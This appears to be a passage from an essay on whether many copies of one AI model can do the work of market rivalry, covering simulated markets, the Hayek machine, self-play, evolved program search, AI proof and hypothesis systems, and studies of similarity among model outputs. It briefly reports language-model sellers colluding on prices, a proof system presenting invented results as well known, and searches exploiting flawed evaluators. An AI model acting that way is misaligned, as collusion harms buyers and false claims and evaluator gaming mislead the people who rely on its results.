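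An owner who wants the copies to bet can pay them to do so. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a market maker, a program that is always ready to trade, with a patron to cover its losses. In one version, anyone can change the published probability of an event from q to p, and then receives

b × ln(p/q) if the event happens, and

b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it does not,

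where b sets the size of the stakes. Suppose b is 100 and the published probability is 60%. A copy with evidence that the true figure is 75% can change it to 75%. It then gains 22.3 if the compound works and loses 47.0 if it doesn't, so its expected profit is 0.75 × 22.3 − 0.25 × 47.0, or about 5. A copy that still believes 60% would expect to lose by changing the figure. The 100 copies therefore leave even this market idle until at least one of them receives different evidence.

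For a unified AI population, this is a roundabout way to share a test result. The copy could write the result in the common notes, and the other 99 would reach 75% by reading it. Betting is more useful when traders would otherwise hide what they know, or when they weigh the same evidence differently. Copies with the same goal and weights have little reason to hide evidence and limited ability to interpret it differently.

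### Markets of language models

Researchers have also put language models into simulated markets. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) uses the double auction to study whether models reach equilibrium as people do. Because researchers know every trader's costs and values, they can measure this precisely. For the same reason, the traders cannot reveal a product or a want that the researchers did not build into the market.

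Identical traders may not settle on the price that theory predicts. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated neighbours trading electricity. In the early rounds, language models traded more electricity than programs that had to learn good prices by trial and error. But when every trader was the same kind of language model, the sellers pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no trader could gain by changing its strategy alone. The sellers' share of the gains was still growing when the simulation ended.

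Sellers can also collude. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that language-model sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages. Groups that mixed models from different companies did not always collude less than groups that used one model. This is a problem for a simulated market inside a unified population. The instances share everything they learn, so they can easily agree on prices, and an agreed price does not independently test anyone's idea. To prevent this, the owner would have to restrict communication and so give up some of the population's main advantage.

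In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a more varied market at Microsoft. Some agents shop for customers, and others sell for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent might search for a restaurant that has empanadas, agua fresca and free parking, then question several, compare their offers and pay for an order. The best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers, but only when the search system worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer.

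Newer models may be less likely to take the first offer. But buyers that take it are a poor test of new products, because a newcomer with a better product may reply second. The market also had little room for new products, since the researchers had generated the menus and the customers' wishes in advance. An agent could learn, for example, that a restaurant had free parking, but the restaurant's agent already had that information.

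Prices can still be useful in such a market. In Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas simulated customers looking for service providers such as contractors. When every customer had an AI agent, providers received five times as many requests, the share that got a reply fell from 48% to 2%, and the net benefit to everyone fell by 88%. Adding a price system recovered most of the loss. *The Coasean Singularity?* also lists congestion as a drawback of AI agents, alongside the benefit of easier searching and bargaining.

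A million instances that can all message each other would face the same congestion, and their owner might well use internal prices to ration the instances' attention. But Krishnan and Imas fixed each customer's preferences in advance as weights on six qualities. In their work, prices helped match customers with existing services and had no part in creating new ones.

### Whether agent trading ends price discovery

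Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* treats this limit as general. It argues that when two programs bargain, each has aims that somebody gave it, and any price they reach was already implicit in those aims. A human buyer who pays $12 rather than walk to another shop, it argues, reveals something no program could have known beforehand. The article concludes that an economy of agents is closer to central planning than to a market, even if nobody runs it.

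The article's main evidence is online advertising, where programs have bought and sold space for more than a decade. It puts the share of spending lost to fraud at 20 to 30%, because buying programs cannot distinguish human attention from bots that imitate it. This is good evidence that a market works badly when its test is easy to fool. But it does little to show that discovery stops when programs trade, because the fraudsters had to find new ways to imitate people, and advertisers still find out whether their sales rise.

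Lynne Kiesling, whose sparkling water example Davidson borrowed, takes the contrary view on her site, Knowledge Problem. She describes a household whose AI agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heat pump overnight. Kiesling and two colleagues treat the household and its agent as one participant in the market. In their account, people look at what the agent did, realise they meant something else, and change its instructions. Discovery therefore continues, on this view, but much of it now happens between people and their agents.

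Kiesling's account seems more accurate for markets in which each agent works for a different person. The Mises Wire article assumes that an agent's aims stay fixed or change slowly, but the people these agents work for can revise those aims as often as they like. The article fits a unified population better, because its instances don't work for separate households. Two instances may bargain over a product, but neither has a customer who can object that it is not what she meant. The price they reach depends only on aims and beliefs that the owner or the model's training supplied, unless the owner offers the product to people outside the population.

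### Miller and Drexler's proposal

Other simulated markets use prices to organise work on a problem. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that the parts of a computer system should buy and sell processor time, storage and each other's services. Each part would manage its own budget, so no central program would need to track what every part required. Miller and Drexler took the idea largely from Hayek.

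Lavoie, who had argued that no computer could replace rivalry, took a strong interest in this proposal. *High-Tech Hayekians* (1990), which he wrote with Howard Baetjer and William Tulloh, discussed it and listed research topics that economists and computer scientists might share. The three thought programmers could learn from economics, and that economists could use simulated markets to help them reason about how institutions work.

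This was consistent with Lavoie's earlier argument, because he had objected to replacing a market with calculation, and Miller and Drexler wanted to extend the market into the computer. Their programs would eventually serve people with different aims, who could choose which services to pay for. An owner who builds a closed market has to supply the programs' income from some other source, and the choice of source determines what the programs will learn to do.

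### The Hayek machine

The computer scientist Eric Baum built such a closed market in the 1990s and named it Hayek. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a version in which many small programs work on a puzzle. Only one program owns the puzzle at a time, and only its owner may act on it. The market works as follows:

1. Each program looks at the puzzle, works out what its own moves would do, and estimates the value of the position they would lead to. It bids this amount, or all its money if it has less.
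2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, makes its moves and collects any reward that the puzzle pays.
3. The programs then hold another auction, and the next winner pays the current owner.
4. A program that has become rich enough creates a variant of itself with random changes, gives it some starting money, and takes about a tenth of its profit.
5. Every program pays a tiny tax on the computing it uses. The system deletes any program whose money falls below its starting amount.

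Suppose a puzzle pays 10 when a program solves it. Program A pays 4 for the puzzle and makes some useful moves. Program B can finish from there, so it pays A 7, makes the last moves and collects the 10.

| Program | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to the previous owner | 7 from B | 3 |
| B | 7 to A | 10 from the puzzle | 3 |

The previous owner's 4 and the two profits of 3 add up to the reward of 10. A makes a profit although it never receives the reward, because B pays for the position A leaves behind. This solves the difficult problem of how to reward the earlier programs when hundreds act in turn and only the last one receives the reward.

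Competition also makes the bids more accurate. If program C can do A's job equally well, it can bid 5, take A's place and still make a profit of 2. If program D outbids B by paying 8 and then cannot finish the puzzle or sell it on, it loses 8. A program runs out of money and disappears if it makes such mistakes too often.

Baum and Durdanovic tested the system on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack was the target, and the programs had to copy its colours by moving blocks among the other three stacks, then declare that they had finished. They earned nothing for a partial copy. Starting from random code, the system learned to copy stacks of 100 blocks almost every time. Its best run copied almost 90% of stacks of 200. The other learning methods Baum and Durdanovic tried copied stacks of eight blocks at most.

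The programs also developed a division of labour that nobody had designed. A few cleared wrong blocks off the copy. About 1,000 others each had a different way of adding blocks, and the one that would add the most correct blocks usually bid the most. A third group declared the puzzle finished.

However, Baum and Durdanovic had given the programs an instruction that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the system reached about 50 blocks. When they added an instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code, the system developed its own way to count correct blocks. But this took so much computing that after a week it could reliably copy stacks of only 20 blocks.

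The system made less progress on the Rubik's cube. In one run it solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. When it started from fully scrambled cubes and earned rewards for partial progress, it learned to solve about half the cube and then stopped improving. On Rush Hour, a game about freeing a blocked car, it solved 15 of the 40 commercial puzzles across all runs, but no single set of programs solved more than nine.

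### Ownership without separate owners

Baum and Durdanovic attribute these results to rules of ownership, for which they cite Miller and Drexler. Every part of the system has an owner, programs trade only when they choose to, and whatever one program pays, another receives. An owner can keep the puzzle by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. If all programs make only profitable trades under these rules, a new program can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the puzzle.

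Baum and Durdanovic checked this by breaking the rules:

- In some runs, the highest bidder did not always win. The system instead chose the winner at random, with higher bids more likely to succeed. It never solved a puzzle with more than six blocks and made no progress on Rubik's cube.
- When programs could get new money without earning it from the puzzle, sometimes because of a bug, they learned to exploit this and stopped cooperating to solve puzzles.
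- When the tax on computing was too high, money drained out of the system and left programs that acted more or less at random.

An earlier system designed by the computer scientist John Holland usually shared each reward among all the programs active at the time. A program could therefore profit by being active when a reward arrived, even if its actions made things worse.

These experiments count against one version of the strong reading. Loss is the part of rivalry that is hardest for a unified population to reproduce, yet one owner reproduced it with bookkeeping, by moving money and the power to act away from programs that misjudged the puzzle. The programs did not have to fear bankruptcy for this to work.

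But this worked because the programs judged differently, so bankruptcy removed one piece of code and left another with more influence. Copies of one language model would share any fault in judgment, so bankrupting one copy would leave the same fault in the others.

The strong reading also concerns aims, and the Hayek machine had only one source of reward. Baum and Durdanovic chose to reward copying a stack of blocks, and the programs found ways to do it that nobody had written. No program could discover that another arrangement of blocks would be more useful, because that arrangement would have earned no reward.

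### Why the approach stayed marginal

The market could reward a useful piece of code only after random changes had produced it. The closer a Rubik's cube is to being solved, the harder it is to find moves that improve it without undoing earlier work. Eventually the next useful piece of code was too long for the system to find by chance, and better prices would not have helped to find it.

Baum and Durdanovic tried to improve the supply of new programs by letting some programs specialise in creating others. These creators earned a share of the profits of the programs they created and of later programs that reused their code. After a week, a system with creators did 30 to 50% better than one that ignored their designs and used random changes. But the creators needed so much computing that the system did no better overall than the simpler version. Baum and Durdanovic also imagined programs that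 would buy and sell information, but could not make this work.

Neural networks later dominated AI research. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, think researchers gave up on markets too early. They point out that in the Hayek machine each program has to value and buy the entire puzzle, even if it will change only a small part. In a real economy, a steelmaker can buy iron ore without buying everything else. They propose dividing a problem into separate goods so that many specialised programs can work at once. However, finding consistent prices for many goods at once is often computationally intractable, and they leave that step to other methods.

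Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also link markets to backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network. Backpropagation starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it. Similarly, in a market, what customers will pay for the final product determines what each producer can afford to pay for its inputs. If the pattern of trade is fixed and each producer can predict the price of its output, the same calculation gives the input prices. This may help explain why market-based AI remained marginal, since neural networks could assign credit for a result without auctions, accounts or bankruptcies.

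They suggest combining markets with language models but report no experiments doing so. Language models could write the long, useful pieces of code that random changes failed to produce on Rubik's cube. An owner using copies of a single model would then have to keep them from all writing the same code.

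## Self-play and evolved programs

In the Hayek machine, new code came from random changes, which eventually stopped producing anything useful on hard puzzles. Two other methods give a single owner a better supply of attempts. In self-play, a program learns a game by playing versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In evolved program search, a language model rewrites programs, and another program, called an evaluator, scores them to determine which ones the search builds on. Both methods have found things their makers did not know.

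### How AlphaZero learns

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), started with only the rules of a game and no human games to study. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, describe how it learns chess:

1. A neural network starts with random weights. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), which estimates the result.
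2. Before each move, AlphaZero searches ahead. It spends most of its effort on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, but a bonus directs some effort to moves it has rarely tried.
3. It makes a move for one side, then searches again for the other. For the first 30 moves it chooses partly at random, favouring the moves it has searched most. After that it always plays the most-searched move.
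4. When the game ends, training adjusts the weights. The values move closer to the actual result, and the probabilities move closer to each move's share of the search.
5. The adjusted network plays more games.

Suppose the network gives a quiet rook move a probability of 5% and values the position at 0.2. The search spends 40% of its effort on that move, AlphaZero plays it, and that side wins. Training moves the probability from 5% towards 40% and the value from 0.2 towards 1. The network will then suggest such a move sooner in similar positions, which leaves the search more time to look further ahead.

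AlphaZero plays both sides of a game with the same weights, so it is like a unified population of two. Training can correct a fault in their shared judgment, because every result changes those weights. However, a game exposes a mistake only if the opponent exploits it, and this opponent overlooks the same things.

The same design learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, but it had to learn each from scratch. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

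### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether AlphaZero had found chess ideas that people lacked but could learn. The researchers looked for patterns of activity in its network associated with the plans it chose. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and if examples of it helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves.

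Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and attempted new puzzles based on the same patterns. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42%, and from 38 to 44%. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the gains were between one and five puzzles. Their combined total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

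In one position, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn that was sheltering its own king. Chess teachers usually advise against this, and the grandmaster had chosen a different plan. The grandmaster later called the pawn advance "not natural" but could see its purpose. On that group of puzzles, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

This is modest evidence that self-play produced new and teachable knowledge. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and no comparison group took the second test without the lesson. Part of the gain may therefore come from easier puzzles. But the new chess principles were a by-product of training to win, much as Hayek thought competition would give results that nobody had aimed at.

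### Going in circles

In some games, self-play can keep changing a player without improving it. Suppose a program learns rock, paper, scissors by always choosing the best reply to its latest version. If it starts with rock, it changes to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, so the program seems to improve every time, but the fourth is the same as the first.

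The program can avoid this by replying to the average of all its past versions, a method that game theorists call fictitious play. When two replies are equally good, suppose it picks the one it has used less:

| Past rocks | Past papers | Past scissors | Best reply | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | paper | paper |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | paper | paper |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | paper or scissors | scissors |
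| 1 | 2 | 1 | scissors | scissors |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | scissors | scissors |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | rock or scissors | rock |

The program's individual choices still cycle, but their totals even out. After 100 choices, it has played rock 34 times and paper and scissors 33 times each. An opponent cannot expect to gain anything against an even mix of the three.

Google DeepMind ran into the same problem in 2019 with AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. Players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. A player who attacks very early may beat one who invests in the economy, who may beat a cautious defender, who may in turn beat the early attacker. A program that trained only against the latest version of itself could therefore forget how to beat older strategies.

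AlphaStar instead trained in a league that kept frozen copies of past players. Its main players played against many of these copies, and more often against those they struggled to beat. But the copies had all been trained to play well in general, so they might never have exposed some of the main players' weaknesses. The league also included "exploiters". Some trained only to beat the current main players, while others looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. An exploiter could rely on a trick that would fail against most opponents, because its purpose was to expose a weakness that the main players could then learn to fix.

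AlphaStar's exploiters had different aims from its main players, although one company owned them all. They were rivals in that only one side could win, and an exploiter could try a strange attack without the main players' approval. AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. But its players had first learned by imitating human games, so people supplied much of the league's initial variety.

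A league seems less necessary in chess, because a player that beats the current best will usually beat weaker players too. Zahavy and colleagues found no substantial benefit from more elaborate ways of choosing AlphaZero's opponents, and they suggest that this property of chess may be why.

### Ten players with one set of weights

Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players to play differently. All ten used the same weights, with an input label to identify each player. One player trained only to win. The other nine also received a bonus for placing their pieces on different squares from the most similar teammate's. The bonus shrank to zero at a set distance and became a penalty beyond it, so that players would not make bad moves just to be different. In total, the team played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

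The main test used puzzles that people had composed or collected because chess programs misjudge them. A smaller version of the single AlphaZero solved about 12% of one set and about 4% of another, which included positions associated with the physicist Roger Penrose. When the researchers let it start practice games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, it solved 76% and 96%. AlphaZero could have learned the answers earlier, but its own games had not led to such positions, so people had to supply them.

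In the comparison with the team, no player could practise on the puzzles. The full-sized team chose one player's answer to each puzzle, using the players' own estimates of their positions. It solved about 9% more than its best player on a set of 200 hard puzzles. On the other four sets it gained less than 2% or nothing, and on one it did slightly worse, though within the margin of error. On some puzzles the team chose a wrong answer when another player had found the right one, so it would have solved more if it had chosen better.

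The team also beat the single AlphaZero in ordinary games. Its best player was 30 points stronger than the single AlphaZero on the Elo scale of chess strength, though it was not the best in any single opening. When the researchers chose a player for each opening, using its results in other games from that opening, the lead rose to 50 points, which means an expected score of about 57%.

In the smaller version, the researchers gave the best player several attempts at each puzzle, with different random choices each time. It solved fewer puzzles than a group of different players given the same total number of attempts, one per player. Players that share weights can therefore differ in useful ways, but here the differences came from training. A label that the network never saw in training would do nothing, so an owner who starts a million instances of a finished model must rely on instructions,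 notes and chance to make them differ, or train the model further.

### Language models that set their own problems

AlphaZero's training depends on the rules of chess to decide who has won. Most questions people ask language models have no such rules. *SPADE* (2026) lists this among the difficulties of using self-play with language models, along with rewards that come too rarely to learn from.

In Absolute Zero (2025), a model writes short coding problems for itself and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check the answers. The model also receives a reward for setting problems of the right difficulty, equal to one minus the share of attempts that succeed, but zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. A problem solved in one attempt out of four therefore earns 0.75, while an impossible one earns nothing. This encourages the model to keep looking for problems it can only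 just solve.

Newer work extends the idea. SPADE trains models in artificial environments that run as programs. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) applies self-play to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which models normally learn from human text. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the usual pair of a challenger that sets questions and a solver that answers them.

A judge allows training on questions that no program can check, but it is a weaker test. Suppose ten instances answer a question, seven make the same mistake, and the system treats the majority's answer as correct. Training will then teach the other three to make that mistake. Running code can prevent this because the result does not depend on the model's judgment, whereas a judge with the same weights may well agree with the seven.

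### FunSearch

Evolved program search starts with a problem for which somebody has already defined a way to score solutions. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied the method to cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. In the card game Set, for example, cards have four features with three versions of each, and players look for three cards that form a "set". The largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards. Mathematicians want to know how large such a collection can be when the cards have more features.

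FunSearch works in a loop:

1. A person writes most of a program and an evaluator to score it. For cap sets, the program adds points one at a time and skips any that would complete a line. The search has to write only the function that decides the order.
2. FunSearch picks good versions of this function and puts them in a prompt, with the best one last.
3. A language model writes a new version.
4. The evaluator runs it and counts the points in the collection. FunSearch discards functions that fail or take too long, and stores the others with their scores.
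5. The loop starts again with the new functions in the store.

The store consists of separate subpopulations, called islands, and each prompt uses functions from only one. Suppose one way of ordering the points quickly gives a collection of 480, while another gives 450 but could reach 512 after several more changes. In a single pool, descendants of the first would soon fill every prompt and the second would disappear, but on its own island the second has time to improve. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a good function from a surviving island.

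In a version of the card game Set with eight features, there are 6,561 possible cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496. FunSearch found one with 512. The goal was specified in advance, so in Kirzner's terms this was search. But nobody knew that such a large collection existed, or which rule would produce it.

### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts by a small language model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that can change hundreds of lines across a whole program and needs only thousands of attempts.

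The user of AlphaEvolve marks the parts of a program that it may change and supplies an evaluator. AlphaEvolve picks one program from its store to modify and others as inspiration, then writes a prompt with their code and scores. It can vary the prompt's instructions at random or evolve them. A fast model makes most of the proposals, and a slower, stronger model occasionally makes better ones. AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on each new program first, and harder ones only if it passes. This saves computing on the same principle as Nelson's inexpensive preliminary studies.

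AlphaEvolve also keeps its stored programs varied. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its use of islands and a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the highest-scoring program of each kind. A good short program can therefore be kept even if a long one scores higher.

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two tables of numbers, each with four rows and four columns, using 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools needs 64, and one found by the mathematician Volker Strassen in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve's method works even for complex numbers and is the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved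 it on about 20%.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It also cut about 1% from the training time of the language models it runs on.

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time on two kinds of mathematical problem. The system did worse when every proposal started from the original program instead of an evolved one, when the prompts lacked background information, or when it used only the small model. Both the store of past attempts and the quality of new ones therefore mattered.

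Others have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system that uses islands, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Google engineer Tamulevičius announced that the company now sells AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers. These customers bring their own problems, so the aims differ between customers, but each run still has one evaluator and one aim.

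Writing an evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If an evaluator for packing circles into a square allows tiny overlaps because of rounding, for example, the search may "improve" the packing by overlapping every circle slightly. The experts learned what they had left out partly by seeing what AlphaEvolve did, much as Kiesling's household learns what it wants from its AI agent by seeing what the agent buys.

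### Independent copies against an evolving population

A later Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, allows a more direct test of whether AI copies need to compete. It looks for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tried it on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

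In the full system, instances share a store of unfinished proofs. A proof checker can only accept or reject, so it cannot show which of two unfinished proofs is closer to success. A cheaper model compares them in pairs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. These comparisons give each unfinished proof an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. The system mostly builds on proofs with high ratings but sometimes picks others.

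The basic system has no ratings or shared store. Each instance works alone, uses Lean's error messages to revise its proof, and leaves notes for its own next attempt. The researchers ran it on the nine problems already solved, and it solved them all, though at a higher cost on the harder ones.

This is a strong result for such a simple system, since the full system was already known to solve the nine problems. It suggests that copies working separately can provide enough variation when the problem is fixed and the test is exact, and that contests and sharing mainly save money. But the basic system did not run on the other 344 problems, so the comparison cannot show what either design would have missed there.

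Two newer systems also did well with simple designs. *h1* (2026) reports solving five of six Erdős problems chosen for a comparison with AlphaProof Nexus. On the sixth, every attempt ran into Lean's time limits. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that proves 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university mathematics contest, using a general-purpose model with no special training. Across eight sets of problems, its first recorded run proved 83.4%. Restarting from saved work raised this to 94.2%, and raised the score on olympiad problems from 5 to 22 out of 24. Shared or saved notes can therefore help a great deal without any rivalry.

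In AlphaProof Nexus, flawed proofs could also easily get high ratings. Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the highest-rated unfinished proofs for problems the system had failed to solve. Many moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words. Others relied on results that the system had invented but described as well known. A model had given these proofs their high ratings, but Lean would not accept them.

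Even Lean checks a proof only against the statement somebody has written. In two of the problems the word "density" was ambiguous, and the system proved versions that Erdős had probably not meant. People corrected the statements and ran the system again, and it solved the corrected versions too.

### Ranking hypotheses in a tournament

For a new hypothesis in biology there may be no quick test at all. Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses before anyone goes to a laboratory. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe how a scientist states a goal and instances of Google's Gemini model take different roles:

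1. One proposes hypotheses after reading the literature and simulating debates among scientists.
2. Another reviews them for errors and novelty.
3. A third compares pairs of hypotheses, often by simulating a debate, and updates their Elo ratings.
4. Others group similar ideas, combine or rewrite the best ones, and summarise what the debates have revealed for use in the next round.

Average ratings across 203 research goals rose as the system ran for longer. But the same system produced both the hypotheses and the ratings, and Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings have no independent ground truth. The rise could mean better science or just more persuasive writing. When experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals, Co-Scientist came first by a small margin, with an average rank of 2.36 compared with 2.5 across all four systems.

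Laboratory tests are better evidence. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, specialists chose five existing drugs from the system's 30 highest-ranked suggestions. Three slowed the growth of cancer cells and two had little or no effect. The researchers then asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer and tested three. Only one, KIRA6, worked. It was 18 times as potent against one type of leukaemia cell as against non-leukaemia cells. But it was less potent against two other types of leukaemia cell than against the non-leukaemia cells, so it might harm healthy cells before it killed those cancers.

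Of seven drug combinations, five worked better than their drugs did separately in one type of leukaemia cell, three did so in another, and two did so in both. In a separate study of liver scarring, experts selected three of the system's suggested targets. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells.

These are useful leads, but they do not show how much the tournament contributed. Specialists chose which suggestions to test, and a fair comparison would also test some low-ranked suggestions and some drugs chosen at random. None of the results shows that a treatment works in patients.

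Researchers had found how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between many species of bacteria. These pieces make their own protein shell but use tails from different viruses, which let them enter different bacteria. Before publishing this, the researchers asked Co-Scientist to explain the spread. After two days, its highest-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed.

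Here a human group and a group of AI instances worked on the same question, which is the kind of comparison that Hayek's argument requires. The AI instances were much faster, but they started with an advantage. The researchers had already done part of the discovery by choosing a question that they knew had an interesting answer, and they stated the question clearly.

*CytoCoScientist* (2026), a newer system for biology, also uses a model to judge a tournament, because untested hypotheses have no direct measure of success. It reduces its reliance on the judge in two ways. It sometimes builds on less-explored hypotheses, even if their ratings are lower. When the evidence cannot separate two explanations, it designs an experiment that could, then uses the results in later rounds.

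### Which jobs of rivalry remain

These systems do most of the jobs that rivalry does in a market, but in different ways:

| | AlphaZero | AlphaStar's league | FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Co-Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied attempts | Search and random early moves | Past players and exploiters | Model's changes, kept on islands | Different roles and instructions |
| Trying without permission | Any legal move | Any legal strategy | Any program that runs | Ideas need a good ranking, then an expert's choice |
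| Outside test | Result of the game | Result of the game | Evaluator's score | Laboratory, for a few ideas |
| Loss | Changes the shared weights | Changes the losing player's weights | Low-scoring programs lose influence | Low-ranked ideas get less work |
| Spreading what works | New weights for both sides | Players learn from their opponents | Good programs appear in later prompts | Summaries go to the other instances |

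Without a rule or evaluator to test ideas, the same judgment decides both whether an idea is tried and whether it is good. AlphaEvolve can run a program that looks absurd, and the result can show that it works. In Co-Scientist, the model gives a low rating to an idea that looks absurd, so the idea probably never reaches a laboratory. An owner could reserve some laboratory time for low-ranked ideas, but each experiment costs far more than running a program.

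The table also leaves out who decides what counts as success. AlphaStar's exploiters had different aims from its main players, but its developers chose both. AlphaEvolve can find better ways to achieve a score, but it does not select for anything the score ignores. An evaluator based on Sony's market surveys would have given the Walkman a low score on every island, so adding more islands would not have helped.

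## Nine copies of Claude on one research problem

An evaluator can select only among ideas that somebody proposes. Many copies of one language model will explore a research problem much more widely than a single copy only if they propose different ideas. Several studies have measured how much such copies' answers differ. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave teams of copies open research problems and scored their work.

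### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as asking for a motto or a product description. They picked 100 of these and had each model answer each one 50 times, at a setting that makes its wording fairly random. A program then rated how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers would score 1. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

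Jiang and colleagues found that a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the largest group of answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver. The researchers call this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind" and warn that combining several models may add little variety.

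Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the comparison with unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. From the original study's answers, they paired those that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request pass 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

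Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared it to a river. In the original study's data, 90.2% did, and only 3.3% compared it to weaving. So the answers had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two main ideas. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, so it makes the models look more uniform than most topics would.

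People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers than the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the request, including one that asked for a poet's startling imagery and one that told the model to avoid what most models would write. All five raised the numerical measures of variety. Among answers that a model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and this could be due to chance. An owner can therefore easily steer copies away from their most common answer, but it is less clear that instructions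 will give them ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had.

### Shared mistakes

Models also make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

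These correlations limit what an owner gains by averaging the judgements of many copies. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between copies but leaves the errors they share. If n copies are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent copies. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies count as 3.6 independent ones, 100 count as 4.8, and 1,000 count as about 5. No number of copies can count as more than 1/r, which here is 5.

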